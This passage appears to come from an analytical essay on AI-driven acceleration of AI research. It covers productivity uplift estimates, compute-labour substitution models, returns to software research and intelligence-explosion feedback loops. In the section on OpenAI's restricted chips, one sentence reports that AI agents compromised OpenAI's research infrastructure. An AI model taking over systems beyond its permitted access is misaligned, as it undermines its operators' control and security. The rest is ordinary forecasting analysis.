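The same goes for a higher figure from Anthropic, whose staff estimated their own uplift at a median of 4x in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but each got four hours of work done in every hour. It is unclear whether the employees meant anything so strong. They may have been thinking of how long that week's tasks would have taken them without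 AI.

### Why time saved is not uplift

That is a different question because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher might spend the morning of an eight-hour day on an analysis that would have taken eight hours without AI, and the afternoon building a dashboard that would have taken 40. The two tasks would have taken 48 hours without AI, so the researcher finished them six times faster. But if the dashboard is only as useful to the project as four hours of ordinary work, the whole day was as useful as 12 hours without AI, and uplift was 1.5.

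METR (2026) tried to measure time savings using 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026. It estimated how long they had worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if several agents were running. An AI judge then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR told the judge to ignore failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

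On these tasks, the time people saved made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on uplift for three reasons. The judge's time estimates were usually longer than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with. Its estimates also assumed a general software engineer, whereas staff tend to do the tasks they are especially quick at. Finally, it didn't always detect when somebody had given up on a piece of work or undone it in a later session.

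The transcripts leave out everything people did without the agent. If a researcher spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings, the day is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The transcripts also include a lot of work that, like the dashboard, people wouldn't have done without AI. METR found that such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time for eight finished pieces of code by one staff member. In a survey at Anthropic, staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

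The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR thinks running several agents at once may save a lot more time, though the extra tasks may be less valuable. If so, the 2025 trial had the opposite weakness from the transcripts, because its developers could not benefit from running agents in parallel.

Epoch AI has applied METR's method to the public code for OpenAI's Codex, asking three AI models to estimate how long one engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours. Nobody can write that much code by hand in a day, so AI must be letting these people produce code much faster. The method counts only accepted code, which excludes most failed work, but it doesn't show how many of the changes were worth spending 24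 hours on.

### Measuring the models instead

Another approach is to measure how quickly researchers' models improve, rather than what the researchers do. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

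This avoids asking people to imagine working without AI, and unnecessary work, such as an extra dashboard, doesn't raise a model's score. But the scores mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and they reflect everything that made Anthropic faster, not just AI. METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration is based largely on evidence that Anthropic didn't let it publish.

Anthropic's estimates are lower than Kwa's, but they don't necessarily contradict his. In April 2026 the company wrote that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa notes that this pace also depends on compute, and that by Greenblatt's rough formula an uplift of 2.8 would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. The gap had narrowed by August. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report said AI had not yet made its research twice as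 fast, while a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

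## How faster researchers translate into faster progress

AI can make researchers twice as productive without making AI progress twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that at the start of April 2026, AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, up from 1.4 times at the beginning of the year. He thinks this made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

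### From 1.6 to about 1.2

Speeding up engineering speeds up overall AI progress by much less, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to software progress, and software is only part of overall progress.

Greenblatt doesn't show his calculation, but a rough version with illustrative numbers gives a similar answer. Suppose engineering has a weight of 0.7 within research labour, and labour has a weight of 0.7 within software research. The weights act as exponents, as they do in Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute, so the pace of software progress rises by a factor of

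1.6^(0.7 × 0.7) = 1.6^0.49 ≈ 1.26

If software accounts for 70% of AI progress, and AI labour does nothing to speed up the other 30%, then

overall speedup = 0.7 × 1.26 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 1.18

The last step is a weighted average because training compute and software efficiency multiply, so their growth rates add. Larger training runs therefore keep contributing at their old rate no matter how fast the software improves.

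The result doesn't depend much on software's exact share. Greenblatt puts that share at perhaps 60% to 80%, which gives an overall speedup of 1.16 to 1.21. Labour's weight matters more. The overall speedup falls to 1.14 if that weight is 0.55 instead of 0.7, and to 1.07 if it is 0.3.

### How much uplift it would take to double the pace

Greenblatt doubted the Anthropic staff's estimate that AI made them four times as productive, but he worked out for Redwood Research what it would mean for progress if it were true of all research labour, not just engineering. He gave labour a weight of 0.55 and software two thirds of overall progress. With no extra chips, his formula gives these results:

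| Uplift for all research labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The first row uses Greenblatt's best guess at Anthropic's uplift in April, and the second uses Kwa's central estimate from July. People can give different answers about how much uplift would double the pace, depending on whether they mean software progress or overall progress. Doubling software progress takes an uplift of about 3.5, but doubling overall progress takes 5.3, because faster research doesn't speed up the part that comes from larger training runs.

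Anthropic gave a much higher estimate in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed.

Greenblatt was very sceptical of this. He thought an uplift of 40 would much more than double the pace, and understood that an uplift of only about 8 was enough to double it in the AI Futures Project's model. Much of the disagreement could come from the weight given to labour. In Greenblatt's formula, that weight would have to be about 0.25 for an uplift of 40 to only double overall progress. He considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The uplift needed to double progress would be 21 at a weight of 0.3 and 3.7 at 0.7.

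If Anthropic's staff were really estimating time saved on particular tasks, ten times their figure might also correspond to an uplift well below 40. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the survey and how much from Anthropic's assumptions about compute.

All these figures leave out growth in compute, which speeds up research whether or not AI helps researchers. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. If compute has a weight of 0.45, that growth multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, with AI labour contributing only a factor of two. Some of that increase would be needed just to keep progress at its usual pace, because new ideas get harder to find.

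### When labour can't replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly well. With enough extra labour, a company could reach any pace of software progress on the same chips. He thinks this is a reasonable approximation as long as labour and compute grow less than thirtyfold. Full automation could increase labour far more than that, so forecasts of an intelligence explosion need a formula that lets the assumption vary:

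pace = [a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is research labour and C is experiment compute, both measured relative to today, and a is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, as it was between code and other work in Kwa's formula. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a), which has the same form as Greenblatt's.

Suppose a company gets ten times as much labour but no more compute, and the two have equal weights. If σ is 2, the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3 times what it was. If σ is 1, it is √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1, and the pace is

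1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

In that last case, unlimited labour would shrink the second term to zero, but the first would remain, so progress could never go more than twice as fast. The differences get much larger as labour grows:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
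| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The elasticity, σ, makes little difference to the pace of progress at the levels of uplift Greenblatt estimated for April. With 1.6 times the labour, progress would be 1.28 times as fast if σ were 2 and 1.23 times as fast if it were 0.5. AI companies could therefore watch their own progress closely for some time without learning whether the speed-up has a ceiling.

Economists have estimated the elasticity between labour and physical capital in other parts of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that these estimates would imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 if they applied to AI research. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of about 6. Jones's main case, with θ at −1, is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5.

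Forethought doubts that these estimates tell us much about AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of giving a factory more workers, not of making its workers smarter or faster at thinking. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, probably because companies find new ways of working that make better use of plentiful labour, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in weeks.

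Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. In that range, compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could slow it a great deal later. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on a fixed stock of chips.

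### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI companies' own choices. They collected annual figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee. If they need the two in fixed proportions, the price should have made no difference. The equation is

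ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, companies will use twice as much compute per employee, and if it is 2, four times as much. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies about six times as much. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute alone would not stop an intelligence explosion.

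They then allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. A test large enough to be useful for GPT-2 might be too small to be useful for a model thousands of times bigger. So they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not help unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

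The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of what companies spent. If companies spend a growing share on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else, but if its price is rising, they probably can't do without it.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They had better data for the first version, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

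The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changes in their data, although the point was to see how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

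The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of the price of compute. An elasticity of 0.89 would limit how fast progress could get, though with equal weights the limit would be more than 300 times today's pace. Both versions also treat all labour as equally skilled, and they cover a period when people did nearly all the research and no company could hire a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast as a human.

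*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Experiments inside AI companies might provide better data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests randomising compute budgets. For example, a company could give similar teams different numbers of chips and see how far the teams with fewer chips made up for the shortage with extra labour.

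### Getting more out of scarce compute

A company can get more useful experiments from the same chips by running smaller ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run gives a reliable answer, the company can run 1,000 tests with the compute of one full run. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model but assume that researchers never get better at it. AI labour might well help by designing small tests that better predict the results of large ones.

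Even a moderate improvement would matter if σ is low. Suppose σ is 0.5, a company has ten times as much labour, and its researchers learn to get the same information from a third of the compute. Then

pace = 1 / (0.5/3 + 0.5/10) ≈ 4.6

Without the more efficient experiments, the pace would be only 1.8, and its ceiling would be 2 instead of 6. A low elasticity therefore severely limits progress only if researchers can't use their extra labour to make experiments more efficient. But they can't do this for methods whose benefits appear only in large runs.

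Researchers can also save compute by stopping bad experiments early. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments that each need the same amount of compute, and only ten are worth finishing. If it could recognise the other 90 a fifth of the way through, it would need only 28% of the compute, so it could run about 3.6 times as many experiments with the same total. In practice, it would sometimes stop a method that starts slowly but would have turned out well. Choosing better experiments to begin with would save even more, though that depends on AI systems acquiring research taste.

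Catching bugs before a run starts is probably the easiest of these improvements for AI to make, but it may also be the most limited. If bugs ruin a fifth of a company's experiments, removing every bug would give it only 1.25 times as many useful results from the same chips. It would also save researchers some waiting.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Forethought argues that this undermines the case for a compute bottleneck, because companies can run more experiments without more chips. A sceptic could reply that researchers need experiments close to the size of the biggest models, and that more efficient software doesn't let companies run more of those if they keep training the biggest models they can.

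Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The field can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend strictly on the number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence that they don't matter, because the number of researchers also grew, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

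AI researchers could also make the shortage worse, because they run on chips themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the compute that runs AI models and the compute that runs experiments as separate inputs to research. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between the two. If it moved half of its experiment chips to running more AI researchers, then by Greenblatt's weights, research labour would have to become almost 1.8 times as productive to keep software progress at the same pace. The earlier calculations therefore overstate the value of AI labour to a company that has to give up experiments to get it.

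### Where OpenAI's restricted chips went

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new rules.

A narrower restriction had a very different effect. On August 7, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the RL work OpenAI analysed, and that the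 total fell by only about 2%.

Researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run, as one would expect if compute was scarce. OpenAI concludes that compute barred from one use will shift to others, and that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where it goes. A rule that applies only to the most advanced models might therefore reduce a company's total research much less than it reduces work on those models.

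However, OpenAI measured how many chips researchers used, not how much they learned. Experiments on other models might have been nearly as useful as the ones they replaced, especially if the results also applied to Astra, or they might have been a poor second choice that researchers ran because the chips were available. The figures cover only some RL work in one week, and they show researchers swapping one use of compute for another, so we can't use them to estimate how well labour replaces compute.

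## Whether further progress gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Davidson and Houlden's simulation used a median of 1.2 for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. That is only slightly above 1, the value at which automated research neither speeds up nor slows down, so the source of such estimates matters a lot.

### Deriving the condition

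The usual starting point is an equation that Charles Jones, a different economist from Benjamin Jones, proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, L is research labour and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ measures how much having more researchers working at once speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same staff make progress half as fast each time A doubles.

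Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. The company starts with one system, and two papers are enough to double its software efficiency. It can then run two systems, and after another doubling, four. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and what happens if it takes only one and a half times as many:

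| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Time taken | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Here λ is 1, and r is about 0.63 when progress slows and 1.7 when it accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so evidence that AI research is getting harder doesn't rule out an explosion. Progress fades only if the work needed more than doubles each time software doubles.

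The two outcomes are closer together if the AI systems duplicate each other's work. With the same values of r but a λ of 0.3, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the third doubling would take about 2.5 months if progress slows and 1.7 months if it accelerates.

Progress can also be very fast with r below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in ten months. Forethought also considers a first doubling of three days with an r of 0.9. The first year would bring about five years of progress at today's pace, the second would bring one and a half years' worth, and the third about one. An observer would struggle to distinguish this from an explosion during the first few months.

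### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because the same equation describes human research. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the whole American economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. A more careful statistical method gives about 0.25. An economy with returns that low must keep adding researchers to grow at a constant rate.

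Their estimates for software are much higher:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Frequent measurements of one program |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | One average growth rate |

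The chess figure comes from Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Their estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate more weight than the others because the data are much better. However, the number of tests measures experiments at least as much as labour.

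For the other four fields, the only data available were an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing relevant research. None of these estimates is significantly above 1. The range for image recognition, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The derivation above depends on how much compute a company needs to run its AI researchers, but the image-recognition estimate measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much data a model needs.

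Eth and Davidson start from these results and adjust them. They raise r by up to a factor of two to account for improvements beyond better training methods, such as scaffolding and ways to make models think faster. They may double it again because better software gives AI new abilities as well as letting it use old ones with less compute. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought puts the chance of one under those conditions at 30% to 60%, if people don't intervene. The adjustments are mostly judgement and about as large as most of the differences between fields, so the final range is based more on what well-informed people find plausible than on measurements.

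### Labour and compute grew together

The biggest problem with the estimates is that they attribute all the progress to researchers. AI companies were also getting far more compute for experiments, so a method that counts only people includes the benefits of that compute in the returns to labour.

More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. American productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues found 67 years of data only about as useful as three years for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but this works only if they have counted the right input. They couldn't even reject the possibility that the researchers they counted had no effect on productivity.

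*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes a calculation that shows how much this matters for AI. It uses growth rates for a typical AI company of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for compute. These are logarithmic rates, so 1.1 means that efficiency triples each year. If labour gets all the credit, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research, then

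r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

But this is the return to increasing labour and compute together. With a fixed stock of chips, AI can increase only labour, which has a weight of one third, so the effective return is about 0.3. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, it would be about 0.6. In either case, progress would fade.

This result assumes that the compute needed for each experiment doesn't fall. If it falls in proportion as software improves, both inputs grow and the return goes back to about 1. The calculation also leaves out the new abilities that led Eth and Davidson to raise their estimate. The same growth rates therefore fit an r well below 1 or somewhat above it, depending on how large experiments have to be and how much a more capable AI system adds to research.

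### Why full automation is not enough

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven colleagues explain why this doesn't follow. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or chips. Their condition for it is

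r × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1

Suppose a company makes its software 10% more efficient. The third term determines how much more capable its models become, the second determines how much more research the company gets done with them, and r determines how much that research improves the software. If this further improvement is more than 10%, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is less, progress fades.

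Full automation doesn't guarantee that the product is above 1. AI might do every research task at a company while good ideas are running out, which would mean a low r. Or the company might have plenty of AI researchers waiting for chips to run their experiments, so making the researchers more capable would add little.

They then try to work out whether AI companies already meet the condition. They assume that r is 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. From past models, they estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. To meet the condition, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

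Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic would have to become 15% more productive at research just by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. If AI gave researchers no uplift then, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported is accurate, productivity rose by about 9% per point. To meet the condition, it would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points.

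The fourfold figure is probably too high, and with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, the gain per point is only 6%. But the threshold may also be too high. If software efficiency rises sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, and research inputs still triple, r is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to a little over 9%. The calculation is still evidence that the loop has been too weak to sustain itself so far, but the margin is uncertain. An average since early 2025 also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

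Even then, the acceleration might not last. Amdahl's law applies here too. If training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Some methods also have limited room to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and his colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It would come from AI labour, but it would run out, as an overhang does.

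An acceleration could also be narrow, because the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that AI research uses. AI might quickly get better at finding more efficient algorithms, because they are easy to test, while the abilities needed in most other jobs improve much more slowly.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

A company can make fast progress even if AI's contribution to research is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a quantity borrowed in spirit from the study of epidemics:

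recursive reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / hardening

The potential gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The company gets only part of this gain, because it still has to find the chips to test the AI's ideas, run the tests and build the good ideas into its next model. Hardening is how much more difficult further progress becomes because of the same improvement.

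For example, suppose an improvement could make later research 20% more productive, but only half of that benefit is realised, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The reproduction number is 0.1/0.08, or 1.25. If a lucky discovery puts the company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, its lead could grow to about 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95 times its original size over the next three generations of models. If further progress instead becomes 12.5% harder, the reproduction number is 0.8, and the lead shrinks to about 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 times its original size.

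When AI does all the research and labour grows in proportion to software, the formula reduces to λ/β, which is r. The reproduction number extends r to companies where people still do some of the work. It could rise above 1 before full automation if the company is good at turning AI's contributions into better models, or it could stay below 1 even after full automation.

In Burtsev's basic model, a bigger budget doesn't change the reproduction number, because the company finds improvements faster but also reaches the harder problems sooner. If its spending kept rising, the company could progress very quickly with a reproduction number of 0.8. A company whose number had just passed 1 might notice nothing unusual. If the number were 1.05 and each generation of models took six months, a small lead would take at least seven years to double.

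This limits what we can learn from METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. AI labour could have caused most of that acceleration without making it self-sustaining. To find out whether it is self-sustaining, someone would have to measure how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and how quickly the remaining problems are getting harder. Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative values for both.

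Measuring a single company might not be enough, because AI companies learn from each other's papers, tools and former employees. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. The number for the pair is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

The time needed to train a new model also limits how fast gains can build on each other. In Burtsev's model, extra research effort helps less and less unless a company can also shorten training time. Forethought estimates that if the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the company could in principle complete any number of runs within 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. But the company would have to use some of its efficiency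 gains to shorten training runs, leaving less for making its models more capable.

### Adding the chip loops

All of these conditions are harder to meet if the company never gets more or better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider what would happen if AI also took over the work of designing and making them. They estimate the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

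| Feedback loop | What AI does | r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | About 4, perhaps less | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | Above 1 | 80% |

The estimate of r for chip technology starts from evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of research input. Only about 60% of that input is human thinking, which lowers r from 5 to 3. The paper then doubles r to 6, because better chips let a company train more capable AI systems as well as run more of them. It reduces this to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and suggests going somewhat lower because many experts think current chip designs are close to their physical limits.

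The loop could be strong enough even if an r of 4 is far too high. The estimate still calls for some caution because, as Forethought points out, the savings attributed to research in the historical data came partly from bigger factories and more experienced workers. AI systems that only did research wouldn't produce that part of the savings.

The argument about chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so r is about 1 before anyone improves the technology, and higher once the robots improve. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but Davidson and colleagues think innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They compare the loop to the growth of the human population, where more people produced more food and found better ways to farm. The population took about 1,100 years to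 double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, then 140, 60 and 40. They expect any such acceleration to end as a system approaches its physical limits.

When several loops run together, their values of r add up. A software loop with an r of 0.7 and a chip-technology loop with an r of 0.6 would each fade alone, but their combined r of 1.3 is enough to sustain acceleration. Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and 90% if AI also automates chip production. These are rough guesses about what is technically possible and leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow progress.

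Another feedback loop works without robots. Better models earn more money, which AI companies spend on more chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that this is already happening and could help sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. This loop depends on customers and investors continuing to pay.

A larger r makes acceleration more likely, but the first steps can still be slow. A company can run better software on the chips it already has, but factories must make a better chip in large numbers before it is useful. If r for software is below 1, AI progress could still accelerate through the chip loops, but no faster than companies can design new chips and build the factories and power plants to make and run them.

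## Whether past software gains came from research or from scale

Estimates of r depend on how fast AI software has improved, and researchers usually attribute the whole gain to research. Some of that gain may have come from training larger models, which a company could not keep doing on a fixed stock of chips.

### Measuring software by the compute it saves

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a level of capability and track how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI would have needed far more compute to get the same improvement without better software. Spread over the years between the two models, that extra compute implies that software became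 2 to 5 times as efficient each year.

Few models can be compared at any one level of performance, so an unusual pair can ruin the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from this pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. In its simplest form,

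capability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years + constant

yearly software gain = 10^(b/a)

Suppose ten times as much compute adds 15 points to a model's score, and a model trained a year later with the same compute scores 12 points higher. Software has then become about 6.3 times as efficient (10^(12/15)).

This method needs figures for training compute, which companies often keep secret. It also usually assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could push estimates up or down, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of one well-known estimate.

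Estimates of software's contribution also depend on the level of capability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, explains that an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match the best current ones. A difficult target therefore makes software seem responsible for nearly all the progress. Choosing a difficult target instead of an easy one could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

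### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

The well-known estimate that Whitfill criticised comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute language models needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other colleagues, reached its sixfold estimate by putting models' results on many tests onto one scale. Two other methods in the paper gave tenfold and twentyfold.

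The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
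| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, simpler regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | – |

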